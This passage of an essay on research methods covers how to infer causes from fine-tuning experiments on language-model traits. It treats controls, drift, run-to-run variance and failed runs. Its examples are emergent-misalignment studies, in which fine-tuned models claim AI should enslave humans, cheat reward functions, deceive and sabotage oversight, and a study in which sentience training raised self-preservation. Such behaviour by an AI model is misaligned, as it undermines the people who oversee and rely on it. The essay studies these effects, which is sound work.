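| 30% | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| 10% | 0.71 | 0.26 |

For selection alone to produce a correlation of 0.59, as in the chat transcripts, a filter would have to remove about 70% of the variants and select only on the two traits. Few real filters are that strict and that narrow, so selection alone is a poor explanation for a correlation of that size, though a good one for a correlation of 0.15. Several mild filters can together remove as much as a strict one. Three in a row that each keep 70% of what they receive leave only 34% of the variants.

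The most direct check is to compute the correlation with and without the filter. *Leveraging electronic health record data to evidence collider stratification bias* (2026) did this for a study of shoulder injuries, comparing results with and without the requirement that control patients had had a scan. A developer that has kept the scores of every run can do the same with its unreleased models. A research team can publish its failed and excluded runs, with the reason for each exclusion.

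If the discarded cases are still available, a researcher can also check the filter's effect by moving the coherence cut-off from 50 to 30 and then to 70, and reporting the share of responses that each variant loses at every setting. A correlation that grows as the cut-off gets stricter may come from the filter, but if it hardly changes, this filter probably isn't the source. The correlation may still come from an earlier filter that the researcher cannot adjust.

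Statistical corrections are less reliable without data on the discarded cases. One common method, inverse probability weighting, gives more weight to remaining cases that were less likely to be selected. Gkatzionis and colleagues warn that researchers often estimate these selection probabilities without interaction terms, although the interaction determines the bias. They could estimate the interaction themselves only because they had data on the families that dropped out. Weighting cannot work after a strict cut-off, because variants that failed it had no chance of selection, so none remain to be given more weight.

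## What a controlled fine-tuning experiment adds

In a controlled fine-tuning experiment, researchers make the variants themselves, so they choose what each one trains on and know about every run, including runs nobody would have published. Suppose a team wants to know whether training a model on chats in which the assistant flatters users also makes the model overclaim.

### One checkpoint and two kinds of control

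The team starts every run from the same checkpoint and uses the same recipe, so neither the base model nor the learning rate can explain a difference between the variants. The team also assigns the data to the runs, so which data a variant receives cannot depend on its overclaiming or on a developer's plans for the model.

The team still needs to compare the treated runs with matched benign controls, which are trained on the same prompts but with plain responses instead of flattering ones. If the treated variants overclaim more than these controls, the topics and wording of the prompts cannot be the reason. Ideally the responses differ only in their flattery, so the same teacher should write both sets at about the same length.

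A neutral-data control is a model fine-tuned on data unrelated to the traits being studied, such as cooking questions. It measures drift, which is the change in a trait that fine-tuning causes regardless of which trait the data target. The scores in this table are invented.

| Model | Overclaiming score |
|---|---|
| Base model | 20 |
| After cooking questions | 24 |
| After the chat prompts with plain responses | 14 |
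| After the chat prompts with flattering responses | 35 |

The flattering variant scores 21 points above the matched control but only 11 above the neutral one. Training on the plain responses apparently made the model more modest, which accounts for the other 10 points. Of the 15 points between the base model and the flattering variant, 4 are drift. A team with only the matched control would learn that the responses mattered, but could not tell how much of the gap came from the flattery.

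### The insecure-code experiments

The best-known experiments of this kind are in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with a response that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new coding tasks. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to a set of questions unrelated to code, claiming for example that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

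The comparison with the original model shows that the fine-tuning run changed GPT-4o's behaviour. None of the three controls produced similar misalignment, which narrows down the features of the run that could be responsible.

| Control | How its training differed | Explanation that it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Secure code | The responses had no security flaws | Any fine-tuning on code has this effect |
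| Requested insecure code | The user asked for flawed code, for example for teaching | Insecure code has this effect in any context |
| Jailbreak training | The model learned to comply with harmful requests | The misalignment is only a loss of refusals |

Betley and colleagues concluded that the assistant's perceived intent matters, since the same code can be sabotage or help depending on the context. The control in which users ask for the insecure code supports this conclusion but does not rule out another explanation. A model trained on those requests may have learned to write insecure code only when asked, so the training may have changed its behaviour on other prompts less.

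Their experiment with number sequences matches treatment and control more closely. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to be evil, had it continue lists of numbers, and fine-tuned models on the results without the instruction. These models gave some misaligned answers, most often when the test questions resembled the training prompts. Models trained on numbers that GPT-4o wrote with no instruction, or with an instruction to be helpful, gave almost none. GPT-4o and the task were the same in all three cases, so the difference in instructions probably caused the difference in answers. The effect may not extend to other base models, since Cundy did not find it when training a Qwen model on the evil numbers.

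Controls are useful during training as well as at the end. Betley and colleagues tracked the probability a Qwen model assigned to certain misaligned answers as it was trained on secure or insecure code. Early on, the probabilities changed rapidly with both datasets, and began to diverge only after about 40 training steps. Someone who had run only the insecure-code training could have mistaken the early change for an effect of the code's insecurity.

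### Harmless data as a baseline

A model fine-tuned on neutral control data can also give misaligned responses. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on two harmless but odd datasets, one of unpopular aesthetic preferences and one of scatological text. The share of coherent responses that counted as misaligned was 5.88% after training on the aesthetic data and 4.52% after training on the scatological data. If the same model reached 7% after training on insecure code, most of that 7% might be an effect that any strange data would have.

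We cannot simply subtract these baselines from GPT-4o's 20%, because the model and the scoring were different. Harmless data is also not necessarily neutral. A model that learns to praise what most people find ugly may also learn to be contrary, and part of the 5.88% would then come from a trait in the data. A careful team would therefore include an ordinary neutral dataset as well as an odd one.

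### Outcomes fixed in advance, and every run reported

The 20% figure comes from eight questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original researchers picked these questions afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour, and that the rate on 48 preregistered questions was only 6%. The controls answered the same eight questions, so the comparison is still good evidence of an effect, but the 20% exaggerates how often the model misbehaves on questions in general.

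A team can prevent this by choosing the traits, test prompts, judge and coherence cut-off before training. That also stops the team from testing many traits and reporting only the one that happened to change.

The team should also report every run under its assigned group, even if the training did not work as planned. Dropping the runs that failed to make the model flattering could introduce selection bias, because whatever made the other runs succeed might also affect overclaiming.

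The same problem arises with reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained models on coding problems with tests that a program could cheat, and trained control models on the same problems with the loopholes closed. This is better than comparing runs that happened to learn to cheat with runs that did not, because the researchers decided which models had the opportunity.

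### Runs and responses

All the responses from one fine-tuned model share the chance effects of its training run, so they don't count as separate pieces of evidence about what the dataset does. To learn that, researchers have to repeat the training and count each run as one replicate.

According to the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, the researchers who followed the Qwen models through training collected 1,000 responses to each question at each checkpoint they tested. With eight questions and five seeds, that makes 40,000 responses per dataset, but only five runs. With k runs and m responses from each, the variance of the average is

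σ²(run)/k + σ²(response)/(km)

where σ²(run) is the variance between runs and σ²(response) is the variance between responses from the same run. Suppose that the misalignment rate averages 20% and that identical runs differ with a standard deviation of 3 points. With 8,000 responses, the typical error in measuring one variant's own rate is less than half a point. As an estimate of what the training does on average, however, that rate has a typical error of about 3 points, and more responses will not reduce it. Five runs reduce it to about 1.4 points.

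Jose and Stastny compared runs in this way. Before some of the reinforcement-learning runs, they trained the model on documents that described reward hacking as acceptable, hoping that it could then learn to cheat without becoming broadly misaligned. Instead, the four runs with the documents were more misaligned, with scores between 0.37 and 0.55, while the five without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. There are 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five, and only one puts the four highest scores in the group of four. If the documents made no difference, the probability of that division would be 1/126, or about 0.008. With so few runs, no result could have given a smaller probability, however many responses the researchers collected.

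The choice of random seed can change a study's main result. Schreiber and Goldstein trained one version of each of 12 open models on insecure code and another on secure code, with two seeds each. The insecure-code version was significantly more misaligned in two of the 12 models with one seed and in five with the other.

The number of runs a team needs depends on how much results vary between runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one fine-tuning run with three seeds. Two of the resulting models had average accuracies of about 76%, and the third had 68.7%. With that much variation, a study would need about 11 runs per group for a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 6.3 points, and about 40 for one of 3.2 points. These run counts are uncertain because three runs give a poor estimate of the variation, and trait scores may be more or less stable than accuracy.

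### Several base models crossed with several datasets

More runs from one checkpoint give a more precise answer for that checkpoint only. In a crossed design, the team trains every base model on every dataset, so a dataset cannot look worse merely because people mostly used it with a bad base model. The score of base model j after training on dataset k is

Yⱼₖ = μ + αⱼ + γₖ + δⱼₖ + eⱼₖ

where μ is the overall average, αⱼ is the difference due to the base model, γₖ is the difference due to the dataset, and eⱼₖ is the noise of the run. The interaction δⱼₖ covers cases like the flattering reviews, which raised overclaiming in base model P and did nothing in Q. With one run per combination, nobody can separate the interaction from the noise, so at least some combinations need several seeds.

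Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape*, used a controlled design because comparisons of public models lack controls and often favour certain model families. They trained 12 base models of similar size on ten datasets, with 1,000 examples from each. They left out two models because of inconsistent test conditions, which left a grid of ten models by ten datasets.

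Some datasets had fairly consistent effects across base models. Alpaca and UltraChat, two general instruction datasets, mostly raised benchmark scores, and FLAN, a collection of older language tasks, lowered most of them. The effects of other datasets depended heavily on the base model. Some base models gained from almost every dataset, while others barely improved. The study measured abilities, not traits like flattery, but its results are a reason not to test a dataset on one model and generalise to the rest.

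### EMERGE

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, used a crossed design with matched controls. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 harmful datasets, such as insecure code and wrong medical advice, to produce 104 variants, and also trained 104 control variants. For 12 of the 13 datasets, the control data had the same prompts with good responses. Their benchmark, EMERGE, scores eight kinds of misbehaviour on 3,202 test items.

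For each dataset, they removed the test items on its own subject, so that a model trained on bad medical advice would not count as broadly misaligned for giving more of it. They then measured how far each kind of misbehaviour moved from the base model's rate, r, towards 100%:

Δ = (r after − r before) / (1 − r before)

For instance, a rise from 10% to 28% is a shift of 0.18/0.90, or 0.20. The table shows the average shifts for four of the behaviours and for all eight.

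| Behaviour | Harmful datasets | Controls | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.429 | −0.114 | 0.543 |
| Hallucination | 0.254 | 0.029 | 0.225 |
| Discrimination | 0.236 | −0.007 | 0.243 |
| Sycophancy | 0.127 | 0.000 | 0.126 |
| All eight behaviours | 0.233 | −0.023 | 0.257 |

The control models changed little on average, so neither the prompts nor fine-tuning in general can explain the shifts. Deception is a partial exception because the matched control was not neutral, as with the plain chat responses in the invented example. Training on the good responses made models less deceptive than they had been before, and this accounts for about a fifth of the difference in deception between the two groups.

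One control, a Ministral model trained on secure code, shifted by 0.275, more than the average for the harmful datasets. No other control shifted by more than 0.09. Secure code was the only control dataset that did not reuse the harmful dataset's prompts, so Domingues and colleagues suspect that training on code in general caused part of Ministral's shift.

They trained each model on each dataset only once, so their confidence intervals reflect the choice of test items but not variation between runs, and are too narrow. The interval for the Gemma-3-12B model, for example, is only 0.213 to 0.225. This matters mainly for claims about one model and one dataset, because noise in individual runs would largely average out over 104 pairs in the overall contrast between harmful data and controls.

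Many of the fine-tuned models also became less coherent. The share of coherent responses fell by an average of 0.265 in Qwen3-8B and 0.230 in Ministral. EMERGE scores misbehaviour only in coherent responses, the same filter that complicated Cundy's results. Domingues and colleagues recalculated the shifts using only test items with scores both before and after training, and the new shifts correlated almost perfectly with the originals. A change in the mix of questions is therefore unlikely to explain the shifts, but this check cannot show whether the discarded responses were more or less misaligned than the rest.

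### Correlated shifts within a controlled experiment

Even when researchers assign all the data, the resulting traits can correlate without affecting one another. Domingues and colleagues calculated how many independent dimensions their eight behaviours amounted to. If pᵢ is the share of the variation that lies along dimension i, the effective number of dimensions is

1 / Σpᵢ²

The effective number of dimensions is 8 if the behaviours vary independently and by equal amounts, and 1 if they all move together. In EMERGE, the first dimension accounted for 77.5% of the variation, the second for 9.8% and the third for 4.1%, and the effective number was 1.63. Shuffling the behaviour labels raised it to 7.38.

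This result is weaker evidence than it looks that the eight behaviours are one trait, because before the calculation Domingues and colleagues subtracted from each variant's shifts the average shifts for its dataset. This removed every difference between datasets and left the differences between base models trained on the same data, plus the noise of each run. They describe the result as the correlation within a fine-tuning run, but a run has only one shift per behaviour, so the correlation must come from comparing runs.

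Invented changes in two traits show how much the subtraction matters.

| Base model | Dataset | Change in flattery | Change in overclaiming |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | X | 45 | 15 |
| Q | X | 15 | 5 |
| P | Y | 15 | 45 |
| Q | Y | 5 | 15 |

Any training affects model P three times as much as model Q. Dataset X mainly raises flattery, and dataset Y mainly raises overclaiming. The correlation between the two traits across the four variants is −0.11. After subtracting each dataset's average for each trait, it is +0.60, entirely because P is more sensitive to training. A developer choosing between the datasets faces the opposite pattern, because X raises flattery more than Y does but raises overclaiming less.

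EMERGE's models differed in sensitivity too. Ministral had the largest average shift on all eight behaviours, and Qwen3.8-27B had almost none. Domingues and colleagues suggest that their training method may have had less influence on Qwen3.8-27B because it didn't change many of the components that combine information across the text. If so, weak training is a common cause of all eight of that model's small shifts. Although the figure of 1.63 is good evidence that some base models are more susceptible than others across behaviours, it is therefore poor evidence that one kind of misbehaviour leads to another.

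Within each base model, Harada and colleagues correlated the gains on different benchmarks across the training datasets, and they found similar patterns in most base models. For example, datasets that produced larger gains on one maths benchmark tended to produce larger gains on the other. Differences in sensitivity between base models can't explain a correlation within one base model. The content of the datasets might, since a maths dataset may improve both maths scores directly.

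### Varying the share of trait-bearing data

A team can also vary how much of the training data displays the trait. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of correct and incorrect responses, keeping the total at 6,000 examples. Mild misalignment appeared when 75% of the coding responses were insecure, but 25% was enough with subtly wrong health advice.

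Because the number of examples stayed the same, a longer run cannot explain why more bad data produced more misalignment. Drift cannot easily explain it either, since it should be about the same in every mixture. A graded response is also harder to attribute to luck than a single difference between two groups. The weaker mixtures that produced no misalignment may still have affected the model. Wang and colleagues tracked an internal pattern of activity that they link to toxic characters, and it was already stronger when only 5% of the data were bad.

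A graded response is evidence that the dataset affects the trait, but it does not show how the data changed the trait. For example, the chat transcripts described earlier add 30 points to flattery and 20 to overclaiming. If these effects are proportional to the share of transcripts in the training data, a quarter adds 7.5 and 5 points, and half adds 15 and 10. Without noise, flattery and overclaiming would correlate perfectly across the mixtures, even though neither trait affects the other.

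Training length is another kind of dose. Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints throughout their insecure-code runs. In the runs that ended in misalignment, the model had acquired on average 93% of the coding habit by the last checkpoint without a significant increase in misalignment. This suggests that a model can learn to write insecure code before it becomes broadly misaligned. However, misalignment may have started rising earlier, because a significance test can miss a small increase. Betley and colleagues found that the coding habit kept strengthening after misalignment had begun to rise, and they doubted that stopping training early would be a simple remedy.

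### Narrow experiments and ordinary post-training

Developers do not normally train a model on thousands of uniformly bad responses. Post-training, which turns a pretrained model into a released one, mixes many tasks, and most of its data are meant to be good. One could therefore object that narrow fine-tuning experiments are artificial and provide little evidence about released models.

Some of Wang and colleagues' results support this objection. A few hundred good examples were enough to suppress the misalignment that insecure code had caused. When the team replaced synthetic data with human-written text, broad misalignment appeared only in models that had become slightly incoherent or had been slightly misaligned to begin with. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks did not become broadly misaligned, though they became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

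Other results show that the effect does not depend on one artificial setup. Wang and colleagues also produced misalignment with reinforcement learning, by rewarding wrong answers without supplying any examples. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes models trained on harmful advice mixed with unrelated ordinary chats. Adding the chats slightly reduced misalignment for some kinds of harmful advice but did not eliminate it.

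The objection is therefore strongest against assuming that an effect will be the same size in ordinary post-training. A narrow experiment can show that a dataset can change a trait, but the change may be much smaller when the same data make up a few per cent of a large mixture. To measure the effect in ordinary post-training, a developer would have to run the whole process with and without those data, much as Murray and colleagues retrained Tülu 3 on altered data.

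Few developers can afford to repeat full training runs many times. Suppose a developer does five full runs that include the flattering chats and five that replace them with plain responses to the same prompts. If the standard deviation between identical runs is 3 points, the developer would have a good chance of detecting only effects of about 6 points or more. Smaller, narrow experiments allow more seeds and controls, and can help a developer decide which datasets are worth the cost of a full comparison.

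## A 24-trait experiment that contains both kinds of evidence

Hunter and colleagues measured how traits correlate across many altered versions of a model and how much training towards one trait changed the others. Both results come from the same runs, so they are directly comparable.

### Twenty-four traits and 240 runs

The traits include sycophancy, power-seeking, cooperation, caring about the user and claiming to be sentient. The three models were Qwen3.5-9B, which is a finished assistant, its pretrained version Qwen3.5-9B-Base, and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. The researchers tried to increase each trait in four ways:

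- They gave the model a system prompt, or standing instruction, to display the trait.
- They put eight questions in the prompt, with answers that displayed the trait.
- They fine-tuned the model on 50 such answers.
- They used reinforcement learning that rewarded the trait.

The experiment used each of the two prompting methods on two of the three models and each of the two training methods on all three. With 24 traits, that makes 24 × (2 + 2 + 3 + 3) = 240 runs.

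After each run, they measured all 24 traits. If b₀ is a model's score on trait B before a run, and b₁ is its score after a run that targets trait A, the spillover from A to B is

S(A → B) = b₁ − b₀

The unit, logit-z, comes from rescaling the judge's ratings. In each run, untargeted traits typically changed about a quarter as much as the targeted one. S includes drift because b₀ is the score of the unaltered model, not of a matched control.

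A test question for one trait can easily measure another too. To reduce this overlap, the researchers had a model write two answers to every question, one high in the trait and one low, and scored both on all the other traits. If the two answers differed too much on more than one unintended trait, a model rewrote the question, and the researchers kept the version with the least overlap. They replaced lost questions with new ones and ended up with 3,683 test questions. A question could still pass if its answers differed too much on just one unintended trait. The training questions came from the same sets, so the training data for one trait may also display another.

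### Three factors

For the correlational analysis, Hunter and colleagues used the 19 traits closest to concepts in human psychology. They counted each successful run as one member of a population, giving populations of 89 for Qwen3.5-9B, 75 for its pretrained version and 73 for Nemotron. These totals include seven extra runs per model that trained the model to display less of a trait.

They then applied exploratory factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden variables, called factors, that could account for the correlations among many measured ones. A trait's loading on a factor is its correlation with that factor. Three factors accounted for about half of the variation.

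| Factor | Traits with the strongest loadings |
|---|---|
| Narcissism | Narcissism (0.86), claiming superintelligence (0.85), risk affinity (0.83), power-seeking (0.81), sycophancy (0.73) |
| Agreeableness | Agreeableness (0.88), caring about the user (0.83), punitiveness (−0.68), caring about animals (0.59) |
| Honesty | Honest humility (0.92), cooperation (0.78), rule-based ethics (0.75) |

Sycophancy and claims of superintelligence are therefore positively correlated across these models. The narcissism factor alone contributes 0.73 × 0.85, or about 0.62, to their correlation.

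The factors were very similar in all three models, with a similarity index of at least 0.92. Random data scored 0.58 or less 95% of the time. But for each trait, the models received the same instructions, examples and training data. If the answers written to display narcissism also displayed power-seeking, the two traits would load on the same factor in every model.

Training strength is another possible common cause. Runs that changed their target trait more also tended to change other traits more, with a rank correlation of 0.45. The researchers subtracted each method's average change before the analysis. This removes the drift common to all of a method's runs, but some runs may have drifted further than others.

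A factor also may not correspond to anything inside a language model. *Generalized Network Psychometrics* (2016) explains that variables that directly affect one another can produce data that fit a factor model well. For example, people's scores on different mental tests correlate, and psychologists often attribute this to general intelligence, but a network of abilities that strengthen one another would produce the same pattern. *Network Psychometrics* (2016) suggests changing individual variables experimentally to tell the two explanations apart. If a hidden factor were the only connection between sycophancy and claims of superintelligence, raising sycophancy by itself would leave the claims unchanged. The spillover measurements are closer to this experiment than the factors are, although training seldom changes only one trait.

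### Effects that run mostly one way

Each pair of traits has two effects to compare, S(A → B) and S(B → A). The table gives two examples from supervised fine-tuning, averaged over the models in which the run succeeded.

| Trait X | Trait Y | Effect of training X on Y | Effect of training Y on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest humility | Narcissism | −0.59 | −0.08 |
| Spitefulness | Power-seeking | +0.43 | +0.12 |

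Training a model to be honest and humble made it clearly less narcissistic, but training it to be narcissistic barely changed its honesty and humility. Such pairs help explain why, in supervised fine-tuning, the effect of training one trait on a second predicted the effect of training the second on the first at only 0.18, compared with 0.56 in reinforcement learning. A developer who wants to know which harmless-looking data would make a model power-seeking therefore cannot find out by training it to seek power and seeing what else changes.

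The effects also depended on the method. In supervised fine-tuning, the effects in the other models predicted those in a given model at 0.71, and in reinforcement learning at 0.63. Between methods, the closest match was 0.58, for system prompts and supervised fine-tuning. The method would matter less if a rise in trait A always had the same consequences.

Correlations among human traits predicted the effects of training even less well. Hunter and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 predict the effects of supervised fine-tuning from research on human personality, and its predictions correlated with the actual effects at 0.32. For cooperation training, the correlation was −0.44. Cooperative people tend to be kind, but models trained on cooperative answers became less agreeable, cared less about the user, and complied more with harmful requests.

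Training models to claim sentience raised self-preservation by 1.10 on average, the largest effect of a benign trait on a worrying one. Self-preservation rose in all three models. Its average loading on each factor was between -0.07 and 0.07, so the factor analysis alone gave no reason to expect this effect.

The two results are compatible, because the factors summarise all the runs and only a few of the runs targeted sentience. For example, suppose someone trained 4 of 80 versions of a model to claim sentience. If the training adds 3 points to their sentience scores and 1.1 to their self-preservation scores, and all other variation is unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 1 on each trait, the correlation between the traits is only 0.13, even though the effect is large. The low average loading may also hide differences between the models, since the factor most closely related to self-preservation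 varied from model to model.

The rise of 1.10 is good evidence that training on these particular answers increases self-preservation, compared with not fine-tuning the model. It is much weaker evidence that claiming sentience causes the increase. An answer describing a model's feelings could easily mention a wish to go on existing, and the model would then learn both from the same text. Fine-tuning in general may also have contributed. Benign training raised self-preservation more often than any other worrying trait, and even training on rule-based ethics raised it by 0.57.

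### Neutral data and drift

Hunter and colleagues trained three control copies of each model on neutral data, which they built in the same way as the trait data but did not design to display any particular trait. In Qwen3.5-9B, training on neutral data changed traits about half as much as typical spillover did.

They also estimated drift from the targeted runs. To forecast S(A → B), they averaged the effects on B of training towards every trait except A and B:

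drift(B) = average of S(A′ → B), where A′ ≠ A and A′ ≠ B

The table shows three of the changes in Qwen3.5-9B.

| Trait | Drift | Change after neutral data |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming sentience | +0.72 | +0.15 |
| Complying with harmful requests | +0.56 | +0.15 |
| Caring about the user | −0.99 | −0.34 |

Drift alone predicted the effects of supervised fine-tuning at 0.58, even without information about which trait a run targeted. The neutral runs predicted them at 0.34. Much of the apparent spillover from a particular trait is therefore common to many kinds of training.

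The two estimates differ partly because drift is defined here as an average of targeted runs. If the content of many of the 24 datasets makes a model less caring, that effect becomes part of the measured drift, and subtracting the drift may remove some of a dataset's own effect. The neutral runs avoid this problem but may underestimate drift, for instance if neutral answers are closer to what the model would have written anyway and so change it less.

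Drift moved Qwen3.5-9B towards its pretrained version. Across the 24 traits, the drift correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the pretrained model's score and the assistant's. Both quantities subtract the assistant's original score, so an error in that score would artificially raise the correlation. The correlation was still 0.72 after the researchers controlled for the original scores. For the neutral runs, the correlation was 0.43.

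Hunter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on almost anything undoes some of the character that a model acquired in post-training. That is consistent with the assistant's drift, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because a pretrained model that had no post-training also drifted. In an earlier version of the experiment, they fine-tuned a pretrained Qwen model on 24 traits and recorded how each run changed its internal activations. In each of the 276 pairs of changes, the two changes pointed in broadly similar directions, and on average about half the length of each change lay along one shared direction.

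Cooperation training illustrates how much the correction for drift matters. The effects in this table are averages over three models, but the drift and neutral-data figures are for Qwen3.5-9B only, so the subtraction is an illustration, not an estimate.

| Trait measured after cooperation training | Effect | Effect minus drift | Effect minus neutral-data change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | +0.84 | +0.28 | +0.69 |
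| Caring about the user | −0.52 | +0.47 | −0.18 |

Subtracting drift removes two thirds of the apparent effect on harmful compliance and reverses the effect on caring about the user, so cooperation data would make a model more caring than other training data do. If the neutral runs are the baseline instead, both effects keep their original sign. Whether cooperation data seem to make a model care less therefore depends on the choice of control.

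The correction matters less to a developer who only wants to know whether a model is still safe after fine-tuning. Compliance with harmful requests rises whether drift or cooperation causes it, and Hunter and colleagues reasonably recommend repeating safety tests after any fine-tuning.

Drift also accounts for some of the asymmetry between effects. S(A → B) includes the drift of B, and S(B → A) includes the drift of A, so the two can differ even if each trait has the same specific effect on the other. A correlation of 0.58 means that drift accounts for roughly a third of the variation in the effects. If the other two thirds were perfectly symmetric, the correlation between S(A → B) and S(B → A) would be about 0.66. It is only 0.18, so the specific effects are probably asymmetric too, although noise in single runs also lowers the correlation.

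### The teacher's influence

Hunter and colleagues also tested for a teacher's influence, using an earlier version of their dataset and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the student. They had three teachers answer questions without asking them to display any trait, and trained a copy of Llama on each teacher's answers. For every trait, they compared the gap between the teacher's and Llama's scores before training with how much Llama's score changed after training.

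| Teacher | Correlation between the gap and the change |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.90 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.71 |
| Nemotron-120B | 0.38 |

Llama clearly moved towards Qwen3-8B and GPT-4.1 mini. The correlation for Nemotron was no better than chance. Chance alone can produce a positive correlation here because the gap and the change both subtract Llama's original score.

In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote most of the reference answers. If the students picked up its habits, nearly every supervised run would have shifted in a similar way, and the analysis would have counted that shift as drift. Reinforcement learning used no teacher's answers, which may be one reason its effects differed. The Llama test used different students, teachers and data, so it cannot show how large the teacher's influence was in the main experiment.

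### Single runs and a single main judge

The experiment used only one random seed for each combination of trait, model and method, so it cannot show which of the 24 traits vary most between seeds. Some may vary much more than others, because noise can differ greatly even between measures taken from the same runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, the models from all three seeds always reasoned in Greek, as they were trained to, but the share of responses that lacked an answer in the requested format ranged from 3% to 41% across those seeds.

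An effect that recurs in all three models is less likely to be luck. But 24 traits have 24 × 23 = 552 possible effects on one another, and if a coin toss decided the sign of each effect in each model, about 69 would still be positive in all three. The effects that Hunter and colleagues highlight are also the largest of their kind, so luck has probably exaggerated them. Overall patterns, such as the predictive power of drift, depend much less on any single run.

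GPT-5.6 Luna judged all the responses. Sunkavalli found halo when a judge scored several traits from the same response, but here each trait had its own test questions, so Luna did not do this. On a sample of responses, Claude Haiku 5.5 agreed closely with Luna overall, but the correlation between their scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.95 for individual traits. The researchers only spot-checked agreement with human raters.

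The two AI judges may also share errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared three language model judges, including Luna, with a classifier built to make the same kind of decision. On all seven sets of graded ratings, the judges and the classifier agreed more with one another than with the human labels. When the classifier was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same answer 96% of the time. If their errors had been independent, they would have done so about 50% of the time.

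Luna also set the rewards in reinforcement learning, which could make those effects look more symmetric than they are. Suppose Luna gives higher scores for both narcissism and power-seeking when an answer sounds forceful. Rewarding either trait would then teach the model to be forceful, which would also raise its score on the other. The supervised runs are less susceptible to this problem because they train the model to imitate fixed answers.

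The training data never display just one trait, and a second judge or more seeds would not solve that problem. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary answers contain subtle cues about many behaviours, and that they cannot cleanly separate the effects of those cues from the way a model generalises. Training may therefore be a fat-handed intervention, one that changes other traits directly as well as its target. Some of the traits also overlap in meaning. For example, training a model to be spiteful raised punitiveness by 0.65, but spiteful answers are often punitive.

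### Twenty-four failed runs

Hunter and colleagues excluded 24 of the 240 runs because the targeted trait had not changed enough in the intended direction. Ten of the excluded runs used supervised fine-tuning, and nine of those targeted traits on the agreeableness factor. Neuroticism training failed in all three models. Training towards agreeableness, caring about animals and caring about the user failed in Qwen3.5-9B and Nemotron. The supervised results therefore include no effects of neuroticism training, and for the other three traits they come only from the pretrained Qwen model.

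Drift may have caused some of these failures. Suppose a dataset raises a model's caring about the user by 1 point, relative to training on other data. In Qwen3.5-9B, drift lowers that trait by 0.99, so the score would hardly change and the run would count as a failure. If a dataset raised claims of sentience by the same amount, drift would add 0.72, and the run would pass easily with a rise of 1.72.

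Researchers who run survey experiments face the same choice when people fail a manipulation check, a question that tests whether they took in what they read. Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019), in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, found 59 articles and 36 dissertations that dropped people who failed such a check. They show that dropping people can bias the estimated effect by an unknown amount in either direction. The bias can remain even when every group has the same failure rate, because different kinds of people may fail in each group.

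Dropping a run can distort the average effect across models, although it does not change the effects measured in other runs. Suppose training towards A raises B by 2 points in a model that responds strongly to fine-tuning, but does not change B in two models that barely respond. If the runs on those two models fail the check and are dropped, the average effect becomes 2 points instead of 0.67. The effects of cooperation and sentience training do not have this problem, because those supervised runs succeeded in all three models.

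The average spillover is probably a little too high because it excludes failed runs, and runs with weak effects on their target also tend to have weak effects on other traits. Even if the failed runs had changed no other trait, including them would lower the average by only 10%, or 14% in supervised fine-tuning. The estimate of drift for Qwen3.5-9B could also exaggerate the decline in caring about the user, because it omits training towards agreeableness, caring about animals and honest humility, and so gives more weight to less kind traits.

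Excluding failed runs from the factor analysis could distort correlations in either direction, because success can act as a collider. If a run failed because of strong drift, the excluded model may have scored low on both caring and agreeableness, and removing it would weaken the correlation between them. If a run failed because its data made the model agreeable but not caring, removing it would strengthen the correlation.

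The check is imperfect, since a judging error can make a successful run look like a failure. Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks*, show that three imperfect checks are enough to estimate how many people a treatment really reached, provided the checks' errors are independent after accounting for other relevant differences. Three AI judges would probably not meet this condition, because they tend to make the same mistakes. It is simpler to analyse all 240 runs under their assigned traits, which gives what survey researchers call the intention-to-treat effect. This effect is also more useful to a developer choosing a dataset, because nobody knows in advance whether a run will succeed.

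## From the effect of a dataset to the effect of a trait

Suppose a developer randomly chooses which training runs include a set of flattering chats, and finds that the chats raise flattery by 20 points and overclaiming by 6. These results do not show that the extra flattery caused the extra overclaiming, because the assistant in the chats may also boast, which could teach the model to overclaim directly.

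Two diagrams fit the result equally well:

**chats → flattery → overclaiming**

**flattery ← chats → overclaiming**

In the first diagram, flattery is a mediator, a variable through which a cause produces its effect. In the second, the chats affect overclaiming directly. Both routes can also operate at once, in which case we have to work out how many of the 6 points each contributed.

### Fat-handed interventions

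An intervention is fat-handed if it directly changes other variables as well as its target, like a thick finger that presses two keys. It is soft if it shifts its target without fixing the target's value, so other causes still affect it. Eronen (2018), in *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions*, argues that interventions in psychology are likely to be both. Therapy for worry, for example, may also improve a patient's sleep, and the patient's worry will still depend on events at work. If the patient's mood then improves, the cause may be less worry, better sleep or both. Eronen concluded that psychologists had no conceptual tools for drawing causal conclusions from such interventions.

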